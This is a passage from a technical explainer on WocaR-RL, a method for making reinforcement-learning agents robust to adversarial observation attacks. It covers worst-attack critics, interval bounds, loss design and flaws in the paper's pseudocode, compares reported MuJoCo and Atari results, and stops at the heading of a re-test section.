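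The remaining step is to show that the fixed point is the worst-attack value. Liang and colleagues argue briefly that the best attacker always induces the worst reachable action, so the worst-attack value satisfies the equation. A slightly longer version of the argument shows why no attacker can do better.

Take any attacker $\nu$, and let $Q^\nu$ be the agent's action values under that attacker. At each next state, $\nu$ induces some reachable action, and the value of that action cannot be lower than the minimum over the set. So $Q^\nu\ge\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}Q^\nu$ in every entry. The operator also preserves order, meaning that a table with higher entries yields a table with entries at least as high. Applying it again and again therefore gives

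$$Q^\nu\ \ge\ \underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}Q^\nu\ \ge\ (\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi})^2Q^\nu\ \ge\ \cdots$$

and this sequence converges to the fixed point. No attacker can push the agent's value below it. One attacker reaches it exactly, by showing the agent, in every state, an observation that induces the reachable action with the lowest fixed-point value.

The proof does not depend on how the set is obtained. Liang and colleagues point out that the same operator covers attacks on actions, in which an attacker changes what the agent does rather than what it sees. The set then contains the actions the attacker may substitute, and computing it does not involve the agent's network.

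### A worked example

An example task has a discount factor of 0.9. From the start, the action "near" leads to state N and "far" leads to state F, both without reward. In each of these states, the agent can go forward or left, and either action ends the episode. The policy goes forward, but an attacker can make it go left in both states.

| State and action | Reward | Next state | Natural value | Worst-attack value |
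|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, near | 0 | N | 9 | −9 |
| Start, far | 0 | F | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| N, forward | 10 | End | 10 | 10 |
| N, left | −10 | End | −10 | −10 |
| F, forward | 8 | End | 8 | 8 |
| F, left | 6 | End | 6 | 6 |

Without an attacker, "near" is worth $0.9\times10=9$ and "far" is worth $0.9\times8=7.2$. The worst-attack operator instead uses the lower reward in each state, which gives $0.9\times(-10)=-9$ for "near" and $0.9\times6=5.4$ for "far", so "far" is the better route under attack.

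In the last column, going forward in N still has a value of 10, because an action value starts from an action the agent has already taken. The danger of N affects only the value of "near", the action that leads to N.

A smoothness regulariser would treat N and F alike, since the attacker can change the same action in both. Choosing "far" avoids the loss only if the attacker cannot change that choice. If the attacker can switch "far" to "near" at the start, the worst-attack value of the start is −9 whichever route the policy chooses. The agent then needs to respond more steadily to its observations as well as choose a safer route.

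### Why stored transitions suffice

The calculation needs no experience beyond the six rows of the table, none of which involves an attack. Each row records a true state, the action executed and its result, so it stays valid when the policy changes.

The policy affects the calculation through the reachable set, which the trainer recomputes from the current network each time. Suppose a later update makes the agent go forward in N for every permitted observation. The reachable set at N then shrinks to that one action, and the worst-attack value of "near" rises from −9 to 9 without the agent taking another step in the environment.

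For larger tasks, WocaR-RL trains a network $\underline{Q}_\phi$, the worst-attack critic, on batches of recorded steps $(s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1})$. It minimises the squared difference between the critic's prediction and a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{est}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(y_t-\underline{Q}_\phi(s_t,a_t)\big)^2,\qquad y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_{t+1},\pi)}\underline{Q}_\phi(s_{t+1},\hat a)$$

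If the episode ends at $s_{t+1}$, the target is $r_t$. The DQN version draws its batches from a store of old experience. The PPO version uses the batch the current policy just gathered, which PPO already uses for its update. PPO's usual critic estimates only the value of a state, so the worst-attack critic has to be a separate network that also takes an action as input.

This form of training also combines steps from different episodes. An attack may require several wrong actions in a row, which ordinary experience almost never includes. If random exploration produces each wrong action with 5 per cent probability, ten in a row happen about once in ten trillion attempts. The critic can still estimate the result of the whole sequence from episodes that each contain one of the steps, because each target builds on the estimate for the next state.

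But the data must include every relevant step somewhere. If the agent had never gone left in N, its records would not show that doing so loses 10 points, and the critic's estimate for that action would be a guess based on similar cases. During training, a DQN agent sometimes acts at random and a PPO agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so both try different actions. This gives fairly good coverage of single deviations, but worse coverage of states that only a long attack would produce, such as a robot being off balance after twenty consecutive errors.

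A co-trained attacker drives the agent into the states where a strong attack does the most damage, so the training data include what happens there. WocaR-RL saves the environment steps this would take, but relies on its critic to generalise to those states.

### Random policies, memory and limited attackers

The theorem assumes that the trained agent is deterministic, which matches common practice in testing. For example, the instructions for evaluating trained robots in *ATLA robust RL*, the public code for ATLA, include a setting that turns off random actions. PPO agents act randomly during training, so WocaR-PPO treats the mean of the action distribution as the agent's action when it computes the reachable set.

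An agent that remained random after training would need a different operator. By changing the observation, an attacker would choose among probability distributions over actions, without controlling which action the agent draws. The minimum in the target would become

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s')}\ \sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid\hat s)\,Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the attacker can raise the probability of an action worth −10 to at most 0.3, and the only other action is worth 10. The worst expected value is then $0.3\times(-10)+0.7\times10=4$. Assuming the attacker could force any action would give −10.

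The error can be large. In the three-state ring from the state-adversarial MDP, the coin-tossing policy has a worst-case value of 50 because false observations do not affect the coin. If the reachable set contained every action the coin could select, the operator would compute a value of zero, as if the attacker decided each toss. For a Gaussian policy over joint forces, the same definition would put every possible action in the set.

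Policies with memory are harder to handle because a minimum over actions no longer captures the attacker's options. For example, a robot might estimate its speed from successive position readings. A false reading may leave its current action unchanged but corrupt the speed estimate it uses at the next step, so two observations that induce the same action can have different consequences. A correct operator would include the agent's memory in the state and take the minimum over observations, because each observation determines both the action and the next memory.

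A simpler approach is to take the memory from an unattacked episode and compute which actions a false observation could induce at that moment. This misses attacks that corrupt the memory first and exploit it later, so it can make the agent look safer than it is.

The question affects the published results because Liang and colleagues write that WocaR-PPO used an LSTM for memory, while their theorem and pseudocode cover only policies that depend on the current observation alone. They say their ordinary PPO agents have this same LSTM structure, but elsewhere in the same appendix they give those agents a fully connected network, which has no memory. If the robots' policies did have memory, the theorem as stated does not apply to them.

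The theorem also allows the attacker to choose any observation in the ball at every step, regardless of earlier choices. Real perturbations may be more limited. A sensor fault might drift slowly, or an attacker might be able to interfere only occasionally. The worst-attack value is then still a valid lower bound on the return, but it may be much too low. In 2026, Xu, Yao and colleagues proposed a method for perturbations that are linked over time. It also estimates a worst case without modelling an attacker, but for a safety cost rather than the return.

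### Interval bounds

The exact reachable set is hard to compute for a neural network, so Liang and colleagues use convex relaxation to find a larger set, $\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, that is guaranteed to contain it.

The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit in the next layer, continuing until it reaches the output. Suppose a layer computes $z=Wx+b$, and each coordinate of $x$ lies within a distance $r$ of a central value $c$. Then $z$ lies around the centre $Wc+b$, within a distance

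$$r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of weights with their signs removed. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because a ReLU never decreases as its input rises, applying it to both ends of the range gives the new range. The whole calculation costs roughly as much as running the network twice.

The ranges are guaranteed to contain the true values, but they are often too wide because the method treats units as independent even when their values depend on each other. For a network that computes $x - x$, an input between 0.9 and 1.1 gives an output range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the output is always zero. In a deep network, this error can grow with each layer.

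Tighter relaxations keep track of how each unit depends on the input, so the output above becomes $x-x$, which is zero. They lose precision at a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, because they enclose a bent function between straight lines. For an input between −1 and 1, the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. At $x=0$ this allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is zero.

For the robots, Liang and colleagues say they combine interval bounds with such a backward calculation, using the software library auto_LiRPA. The introductory script in auto_LiRPA's *Examples* computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each output of a small image network when the perturbation is limited in $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same kind of limit used in the standard observation attacks.

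For a game, WocaR-DQN computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's score for each action, then uses these bounds to find the set of reachable actions. It counts an action as reachable if its upper bound is above the lower bound of every other action. Suppose three actions have scores between 4 and 6, 3 and 5, and 1 and 3.5. The third is excluded because its upper bound of 3.5 is below the first action's lower bound of 4, and the other two remain. The second may be included even though it isn't reachable, because there may be no single observation that raises its score to 5 and also lowers the first action's score to 4.

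For a robot, the set is a box containing every combination of joint forces within each joint's bounds. This adds further looseness. If a policy always applies the same force to two joints, and that force can vary between −0.1 and 0.1, the reachable actions form a line. Exact bounds on each joint still give a square, which includes corners where the joints push in opposite directions. A tighter relaxation cannot correct this, because the bounds are already exact.

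### When a lower bound gives the wrong ranking

Adding actions to a set can lower the minimum value over it but never raise it. Replacing the true reachable set with its superset $\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ therefore never raises the values the operator computes from a given table, and the fixed point of the resulting operator is a lower bound on the worst-attack value.

Such a bound can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose state F in the worked example has a third action worth −20. No permitted observation would make the agent take this action, but loose bounds include it in the reachable set.

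| Action at the start | True worst-attack value | Value with the loose set |
|---|---|---|
| Near | −9 | −9 |
| Far | 5.4 | −18 |

The value of "far" drops to $0.9\times(-20)=-18$, and "near" now appears the better route. Both numbers in the last column are valid lower bounds, but an agent that maximises them will choose "near", for which the true worst case is −9, and give up a guaranteed return of 5.4.

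This example weakens Liang and colleagues' claim that their method increases the worst-case value by raising a lower bound on it. Switching from "far" to "near" raises the bound from −18 to −9 but lowers the true worst-case value from 5.4 to −9. Raising the bound does raise the value that the agent is certain to reach, but it reliably improves the true worst case only if the bound is about equally loose for the policies being compared. Liang and colleagues suggest improving their method with tighter relaxations.

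Small errors can also accumulate over an episode. Suppose the extra actions lower the minimum in each state by no more than $\delta$. Each application of the operator adds an error of at most $\gamma\delta$ and shrinks the errors carried over from later states by a factor of $\gamma$, so the total error is at most

$$\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\gamma^3\delta+\cdots=\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

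With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 99 times the error in a single step. The total reaches that size only if the loose actions matter in nearly every state the agent would pass through. Even so, bounds that look tight at each step can give a very pessimistic estimate for a long task.

A smooth policy changes little within the ball, so its reachable set is small. Training for smoothness usually also tightens the bounds on the policy's network. WocaR-RL includes a smoothness regulariser partly because of these effects on the worst-case estimate.

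### From the operator to a trained critic

The lower bound holds for the operator's exact fixed point, but WocaR-RL approximates that point with a trained network, and training does not preserve the guarantee. If the data contain few steps near a dangerous state, the critic may overestimate that state's value, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

For robots, the minimum in the target is also approximate. The set $\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ contains infinitely many actions, so WocaR-PPO uses 50 steps of gradient descent on the critic to look for the worst one. Liang and colleagues found that this converged to a good solution. The search took 1.68 seconds for a batch of 128 steps and made up 18 per cent of total training time.

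The search can, however, converge without finding the lowest point. Suppose the critic's value has one dip to 4 and another to −3 within the set. A search that starts near the shallower dip will settle at 4, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the target will be 6.3 points too high. A search that starts from the agent's own action may be especially prone to this error, because a trained policy tends to choose actions near a peak of the critic, where the slope is almost flat and gives little indication of which direction leads to the lowest point.

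Taking the minimum also introduces an error in the other direction, because it tends to select actions whose values the critic has underestimated. If five actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate will be about 2.3 below the true value on average. The actions an attacker might induce are often ones the agent has rarely taken, so the critic's errors may be larger for them.

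| Approximation | Likely effect on the estimated worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Reachable set too large | Too low |
| Incomplete search for the worst action | Too high |
| Minimum over noisy estimates | Too low |
| Few data from states that attacks lead to | Either direction |

These errors may partly cancel, but the result is not guaranteed to lie below the true worst-case return, so the critic's output is better used as a training signal than as a certified bound. Separate certification methods calculate guarantees for trained agents.

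Liang and colleagues tested the signal by comparing the critic's average estimates during training with the agents' returns under attack, for PPO, SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO on Walker2d and Ant. The estimates followed the same trend as the returns, which supports using the critic to judge which agents are becoming more robust. The comparison does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low, because the training code rescales rewards, so the estimates are single-digit numbers while the returns run into the thousands. The returns under these attacks are also only an upper limit on the true worst-case return.

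### Interval bounds or gradient search

Liang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they computed the reachable set for the robots. Their pseudocode for WocaR-PPO uses interval bounds for the range of the policy's output and a noisy gradient search for the smoothness regulariser. In their implementation notes, they report the reverse, with PGD used to bound the policy's output and convex relaxation used for the regulariser. The same conflict appears in *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2023), a doctoral dissertation by one of the method's developers. It should be possible to tell from the group's public training code which technique produced the published scores.

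The difference matters because PGD and interval bounds err in opposite directions. PGD searches the ball for observations that push the policy's output as high or as low as possible. An attacker could produce every output PGD finds, but the search may miss the most extreme ones. In the worked example, if the search missed the observation that makes the agent go left in N, the reachable set there would contain only "forward", and the worst-attack value of "near" would be 9 instead of −9.

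If the action is a single number and the policy is continuous, an attacker can reach every value between the two extremes that PGD finds. The search therefore gives a subset of the true reachable set, and the exact fixed point is an upper bound on the worst-case value. With several joints, the result is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the box may leave out extreme forces that the search missed and may include combinations that no observation produces.

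If the robot experiments used PGD, the argument that WocaR-RL optimises a lower bound does not apply to them, even if the critic is accurate. The estimate would be open to the same objection that Liang and colleagues raise against trained attackers, that an incomplete search makes the agent look safer than it is. Using PGD might still have produced better agents, as SA-PPO's robots did better when noisy search replaced convex relaxation.

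The Atari agents do not have this ambiguity. The pseudocode for WocaR-DQN uses interval bounds on the network that selects the agent's actions, and Liang and colleagues report computing these bounds with RADIAL's verification algorithms. Because the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the trainer can also find the exact minimum of the critic's values by comparing them all, so the Atari version needs no gradient search at either stage.

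## WocaR-RL: training a policy on the estimate

The worst-attack critic's estimates only help if they change what the agent does, so Liang and colleagues add two terms to the loss of an ordinary algorithm. One favours actions with high worst-attack values, and the other smooths the policy, most heavily in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

### The combined loss

The first added term is the worst-attack policy loss, averaged over a batch of $N$ recorded states:

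$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wst}}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\underline{Q}_\phi(s_t,a)$$

Minimising it moves probability towards actions that the worst-attack critic rates highly, just as an ordinary actor-critic algorithm moves it towards actions with high natural values. The full loss for the policy is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wst}}+\kappa_{\mathrm{reg}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

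where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the loss of the base algorithm, such as PPO, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the smoothness regulariser. The two coefficients set how much each addition counts. The critic trains at the same time on its own loss.

In the two-route example, "near" had a natural value of 9 and a worst-attack value of −9, while "far" had 7.2 and 5.4. If the agent adds $k$ times the worst-attack value to the natural value, "near" scores $9-9k$ and "far" scores $7.2+5.4k$. The scores are equal at $k=0.125$, and "far" scores higher for any larger $k$. Switching from "near" to "far" lowers the natural value by 1.8 and raises the worst-attack value by 14.4.

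The worst-attack loss scores the actions the policy takes when it observes the true state, so it assumes that the attack begins one step later. If the attacker can switch "far" to "near" at the start, the true worst case is −9, but the loss still uses a value of 5.4 for a policy that picks "far". The loss also treats the critic's values as fixed, so its gradient does not train the policy to shrink its reachable action set, which is left to the regulariser. Liang and colleagues prove that their operator correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but they do not prove that a step on the combined loss improves the policy's worst-case return.

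### Smoothing the states that matter

The regulariser in SA-PPO counts every state equally. WocaR-RL multiplies the penalty in each state by a state importance weight, the gap between the best and worst natural action values there:

$$w(s)=\max_{a}Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_{a}Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}w(s_t)\max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)}\mathrm{Dist}\big(\pi_\theta(s_t),\pi_\theta(\hat s)\big)$$

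Here $\mathrm{Dist}$ is any measure of the difference between two action distributions. When Liang and colleagues calculated the weights for a DQN agent playing Pong, a state with the ball close to the agent's paddle had a high weight. In a low-weight state, the choice of action made little difference to later rewards.

In the example, going forward in N earns 10 and going left loses 10, so N has a weight of 20. The rewards in F are 8 and 6, so F has a weight of 2. The same change in the policy's output therefore carries ten times the penalty in N as in F.

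Smoothing can also change which route is best. If it stops the attacker from making the agent go left in N, the worst-attack value of "near" rises from −9 to 9. "Near" then scores $9+9k$, while "far" scores at most $7.2+7.2k$ even if smoothing also protects F. "Near" is therefore better for every $k$, and the agent no longer has to give up natural return for safety.

Because the weight comes from natural values, it can miss states where a choice matters only under attack. At the start, the natural values of the two routes differ by just 1.8, but their worst-attack values differ by 14.4. WocaR-PPO happens to avoid this problem. PPO has no natural $Q$ network, so Liang and colleagues substitute $V(s)-\min_a\underline{Q}_\phi(s,a)$, the natural value of the state minus its lowest worst-attack action value. For an agent that takes the near route and goes forward, the two formulas give these weights:

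| State | Gap in natural action values | WocaR-PPO's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.8 | 18 |
| N | 20 | 20 |
| F | 2 | 2 |

With exact values, WocaR-PPO's weight cannot be negative, because the minimum cannot exceed the policy's natural value. Errors in trained critics could make the weight negative, which would reward the policy for being sensitive to perturbations.

### One iteration of WocaR-PPO

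WocaR-PPO repeats six steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy without an attacker and records a batch of experience.
2. The trainer uses the observed returns to update the ordinary value critic and to estimate each action's advantage $\hat A_t$, which is how much better it turned out than the critic expected.
3. For each next state, the trainer bounds the actions that an attacker could induce within the current radius. It then searches those bounds for the action that the worst-attack critic rates lowest.
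4. The trainer uses the value of that action to build a target and updates the worst-attack critic.
5. The trainer calculates the importance weights and, around each recorded state, searches for the observation that moves the policy's output furthest.
6. The trainer updates the policy, using the importance-weighted regulariser and a modified PPO objective.

The modified objective replaces the advantage with

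$$X_t=\hat A_t+\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}\,\underline{Q}_\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

and otherwise keeps PPO's clipping. Suppose an agent in the example chooses its route by tossing a fair coin. The start then has a natural value of 8.1, and the advantages are 0.9 for "near" and −0.9 for "far". Ordinary PPO would make "near" more likely. With $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}=0.8$, the combined signals are $0.9-7.2=-6.3$ for "near" and $-0.9+4.32=3.42$ for "far", so the update favours "far".

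Unlike an advantage, a worst-attack value is not measured relative to the average in its state. If every action in a state has a high worst-attack value, these values push up the probability of whichever action is sampled. For small updates, the shared part of this push cancels out on average across many samples, leaving the difference between the actions, but it still makes individual updates noisier. Subtracting an estimate of the state's average worst-attack value would reduce the noise, but the published pseudocode does not include this step.

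The pseudocode also contains three apparent slips. It minimises the modified PPO objective instead of maximising it, which would make good actions less likely. It also multiplies the regulariser by $w(s)$ twice. Taken literally, this would make N count 100 times as much as F instead of ten times. The pseudocode for a third version of the method, which uses A2C, calculates the regulariser but leaves it out of the policy update. Sun's dissertation repeats all three slips.

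### WocaR-DQN and its three Q networks

In DQN, one network both estimates values and determines the policy, so adding pessimism to it would mean losing the estimate of natural value. WocaR-DQN therefore trains separate networks:

| Network | What it estimates | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary $Q_v$ | Return from the best play without an attacker | Natural part of the training target, and importance weights |
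| Worst-attack $\underline{Q}_\phi$ | Return of the robust network's policy under the strongest attack | Pessimistic part of the training target |
| Robust $Q_r$ | A mixture of the two | Choosing the agent's actions |

The agent usually takes the action that $Q_r$ rates highest and occasionally acts at random. It stores each step, and the trainer draws batches from the store. On each batch, the trainer first updates $Q_v$ with the usual DQN rule. It then bounds the outputs of $Q_r$ to find the reachable actions at the next state, and updates the worst-attack critic using the lowest-valued one. Finally, it updates $Q_r$ towards a mixed target, with an added smoothness penalty:

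$$y^r=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\Big[(1-\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}})\,Q_{v'}(s',a')+\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}\,\underline{Q}_\phi(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $Q_{v'}$ is a slowly updated copy of the ordinary network, which DQN uses to keep its targets stable. In the mixture, $Q_{v'}$ estimates the return when the agent plays as well as possible without an attacker, while the worst-attack critic evaluates the robust policy that the agent actually follows. $Q_{v'}$ can therefore overstate the robust policy's natural return.

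The target also delays the effect of an attack by another step. At N, going forward has a value of 10 in both networks, because the attacker cannot undo an action the agent has already taken. The maximum inside the target is therefore 10, so "near" gets a value of $0.9\times10=9$, while "far" gets $0.9\times8=7.2$. The robust network ranks "near" above "far" for any $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$, although the general form of the loss would favour "far".

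Suppose we add one uneventful step, with only one available action, before N and another before F. The new step before N has a natural value of 9 and a worst-attack value of −9, so their equally weighted mixture is zero. The same mixture before F is 6.3, so the robust network now chooses "far". The delay should matter little in an Atari game if danger builds up over many steps, but it could matter in a task where one wrong action ends the episode.

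### Why the pessimism comes in slowly

During training, WocaR-RL increases the attack radius and the weight on the worst-attack value. In WocaR-DQN, the weight rises more slowly than the radius.

| Agent | Final $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah | 0.8 | Linear increase from 0 |
| WocaR-PPO on Ant | 0.5 | Exponential increase from 0 |
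| WocaR-DQN on Atari | 0.5 | 0 for the first 2 million steps, then an exponential increase over 4 million |

When Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) adapted WocaR to SAC in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, they also raised the weight from zero. They phased in the radius and the weight to limit poor exploration and overly pessimistic learning.

In the two-route example, the attacker can make the agent go left in N early in training, so a high initial weight on the worst case would push the agent to choose "far". A PPO agent that always went "far" would stop collecting data from N. Its regulariser covers only the states in the latest batch, so it would no longer smooth the policy at N directly, and the agent might never learn that "near" can be made safe. Increasing the weight gradually gives the agent time to learn the task and smooth its policy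 in N before the penalty for going there becomes large.

The estimates are also least reliable at the start of training, when the critic's values are close to arbitrary and taking a minimum over them causes a larger downward error. Starting with a small radius reduces this error because it leaves fewer actions to minimise over. At a radius of zero, the reachable set contains only the agent's own action, and the worst-attack value equals the policy's natural value.

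### An inverted coefficient

The formula above for WocaR-DQN's mixed target matches Liang and colleagues' description, but their pseudocode reverses the coefficients, giving the natural value a weight of $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ and the worst-attack value a weight of $1-\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$. Under that version, the robust network would learn entirely from the worst-attack critic when $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}=0$.

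This contradicts the rest of the paper. In the general loss, setting $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ to zero removes the worst-attack term. Liang and colleagues also write that a value near zero makes training similar to the ordinary kind, and that a high value gives the worst case more weight. The schedule would make little sense under the printed formula, since training would begin with full weight on the worst case even though the agent is meant to become more cautious gradually. The reversal is most likely a mistake in the pseudocode, although Sun's dissertation repeats it a year later. The group's training code would show whether the mistake also affected the experiments.

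Even if it did, the effect may have been limited. WocaR-DQN's coefficient ends at 0.5, where the two formulas are identical. They differ most during the first 2 million steps. If the radius is still close to zero then, the worst-attack values are close to the natural ones, so even with the printed formula, training would start out much like ordinary training.

### Raising the corner and shrinking the region

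Liang and colleagues explain their design geometrically. If a task has two states, we can plot any policy as a point whose coordinates are its values in those states. Dadashi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the points for all policies in a finite task form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The values that one policy can have under the permitted attacks form a smaller polytope inside it. The smaller polytope's lower-left corner is the policy's worst-attack value. A single point can be lowest in both coordinates because the best attacker minimises the policy's value in every state at once.

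For the policy that goes forward in both N and F, the smaller polytope is a rectangle. The policy's value ranges from −10 to 10 in N and from 6 to 8 in F, so the natural value is at the upper-right corner, (10, 8), and the worst-attack value is at the lower-left, (−10, 6). The sides are 20 and 2 long, which are also the two importance weights. Smoothing the policy in N collapses the rectangle to a line from (10, 6) to (10, 8).

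The range of values at the start depends on the route. It runs from −9 to 9 under "near" and from 5.4 to 7.2 under "far". Switching from "near" to "far" therefore raises the lower end by 14.4 and reduces the upper end by 1.8.

Liang and colleagues argue that smoothness methods shrink the region but may leave its worst value low, while training against an attacker raises the worst value without controlling the region's size. WocaR-RL tries to both shrink the region and raise its worst value. The contrast between the earlier methods is less sharp in practice, because the strongest ATLA agents also had a smoothness regulariser. The two aims are also linked, since raising the worst value brings it closer to the natural value if the natural value stays the same.

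### Which parts of the method help

To test the components, Liang and colleagues removed them one at a time from WocaR-PPO on all four robots.

Without the importance weight, the agents were less robust. On HalfCheetah, the weight was especially useful under the learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, although the version without it still matched or beat the other methods. Adding the weight to SA-PPO also improved robustness on all four robots. This suggests that the weight helps smoothness training whether or not the agent also trains on worst-attack values.

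Removing the whole regulariser also reduced robustness, but on Hopper the resulting agent still outperformed ATLA and PA-ATLA agents without their regularisers. Liang and colleagues conclude that the worst-attack policy loss makes the decisive contribution. The comparison supports the claim that this loss can replace a trained attacker, at least on Hopper, but it does not measure how much the loss adds to an agent that already has importance-weighted smoothing. Comparing WocaR-PPO with SA-PPO plus the importance weight would come close to measuring this, since the latter is nearly the same as WocaR-PPO with $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ set to zero. Liang and colleagues discuss that agent only as evidence for the weight.

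In the last experiment, Liang and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with 40 values of $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ between 0 and 1, and plotted ten of them. Agents with higher returns under attack had lower natural returns, as in the two-route example, where the safer route's natural return is 1.8 points lower.

They also report that with $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ close to zero, agents earned high natural returns but did extremely badly under attack, much like ordinary PPO. This is surprising if the regulariser was still active, because it should have made the agents behave more like SA-PPO. Either the smoothing was weak in these runs or the agents were less like PPO than described.

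Liang and colleagues say that by adjusting the weight they can always find an agent that does better than the other robust methods both with and without an attacker. But the Walker2d agent in their main results had a natural return of 4,156, compared with 4,487 for SA-PPO and 5,251 for RADIAL-PPO. It had the highest return under the strongest attack, so the choice between the three methods on that robot depends on how much natural return the user is willing to give up.

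## How WocaR agents performed in 2022 and in a 2025 re-test

Two groups have tested WocaR agents on the standard MuJoCo robots, with conflicting results. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found that WocaR-PPO was the most robust method on all four robots. In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues trained new agents with the published code and found that WocaR-PPO was the most robust PPO method on Walker2d but less robust than ordinary PPO on Ant. Below, an agent's worst score is its lowest average return under any of the attacks tried.

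### Robot results in 2022

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-PPO with five other methods. They attacked each agent with random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD at the usual radii, and averaged its return over 50 episodes. They trained 100 attackers each for SA-RL and PA-AD and reported the most damaging one. They trained 30 critics for Robust Sarsa. The table gives the worst scores.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
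|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 160 | 804 | −660 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 1,439 | 1,395 | 2,674 | 1,544 |
| ATLA | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,529 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,390 | 2,722 | 4,269 | 3,164 |

PA-AD was the most damaging attack in 21 of these 24 cases. Two of the exceptions are WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA on Hopper. Under PA-AD they scored 2,579 and 2,521, a difference that could easily be due to chance in averages over 50 episodes. Under SA-RL, WocaR-PPO scored 2,390 and PA-ATLA only 1,529. PA-ATLA had trained against PA-AD attackers, so its results fit the pattern of agents doing best against a familiar opponent. WocaR-PPO had trained against no attacker and did about equally well against both.

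WocaR-PPO beat PA-ATLA by 474 points on Walker2d, 429 on HalfCheetah and only 178 on Ant. But under the MAD attack, PA-ATLA scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah and Ant, and RADIAL-PPO scored higher on Walker2d. Among the robust agents, WocaR-PPO had the highest natural return only on Ant.

Each row reports one agent per robot. Liang and colleagues write that they chose agents "with medium performance" from 30 because results vary a lot between training runs, but they do not say how they measured performance. Zhang and colleagues had used a more explicit rule in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They ranked 21 agents by their lowest score under four attacks that needed less computation, took the median agent, and only then trained attackers against it.

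Many of the rivals' scores also seem to come from earlier papers. Liang and colleagues write that they "reproduce" the ATLA and PA-ATLA results. Outside the PA-AD column, nearly all the average scores for PPO, SA-PPO and ATLA are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, which would be very unlikely if Liang's group had trained and attacked new agents. WocaR's developers therefore tuned the attackers used against their own agents, while most of the rivals' scores came from attackers tuned by other researchers. If the developers searched less thoroughly for a strong attacker, WocaR-PPO would look more robust than it was. However, they trained 100 attackers of each type, about as many as the earlier group.

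### Atari results in 2022

On the Atari games, Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-DQN with ordinary DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. The worst scores below are the lowest under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD attacks at a radius of 3/255.

| Method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 18.7 | 9.5 | 489 | 4,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 13.2 | 10.8 | 508 | 1,290 |
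| WocaR-DQN | 19.7 | 12.3 | 754 | 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN had the highest worst score in all four games, by a wide margin in BankHeist and RoadRunner. But PA-AD still cut its RoadRunner score by more than four-fifths, from 44,156 without an attacker. In Freeway it lost about three-fifths of its score.

Liang and colleagues highlight that WocaR-DQN scored 539 per cent more than RADIAL-DQN under PA-AD in RoadRunner. However, RADIAL-DQN was the weakest of the robust agents in that test. WocaR-DQN scored 49 per cent more than the next best agent, SA-DQN, which scored 5,516.

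At the smaller radius of 1/255, WocaR-DQN lost much of its advantage over SA-DQN. Under PA-AD, WocaR-DQN scored 38,954 in RoadRunner and SA-DQN scored 38,432, but individual episodes varied by more than 3,500 points. In BankHeist, the scores were 1,096 and 1,054. WocaR-DQN kept a clear lead only in Freeway, with 24.9 against 20.1.

It is unclear how precise these averages are, because Liang and colleagues describe the same results as averages over 50 episodes in one place and over 1,000 in another. The 1.5-point lead over RADIAL-DQN in Freeway at the larger radius would be far beyond sampling error with 1,000 episodes, but only about twice the standard error with 50.

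The only image-based comparison with a method that co-trains an attacker uses A2C in BankHeist. Under the PA-AD attack with perturbations of up to 3/255, WocaR-A2C scored 879 and PA-ATLA scored 757, with standard deviations of about 130 between episodes.

### The re-test

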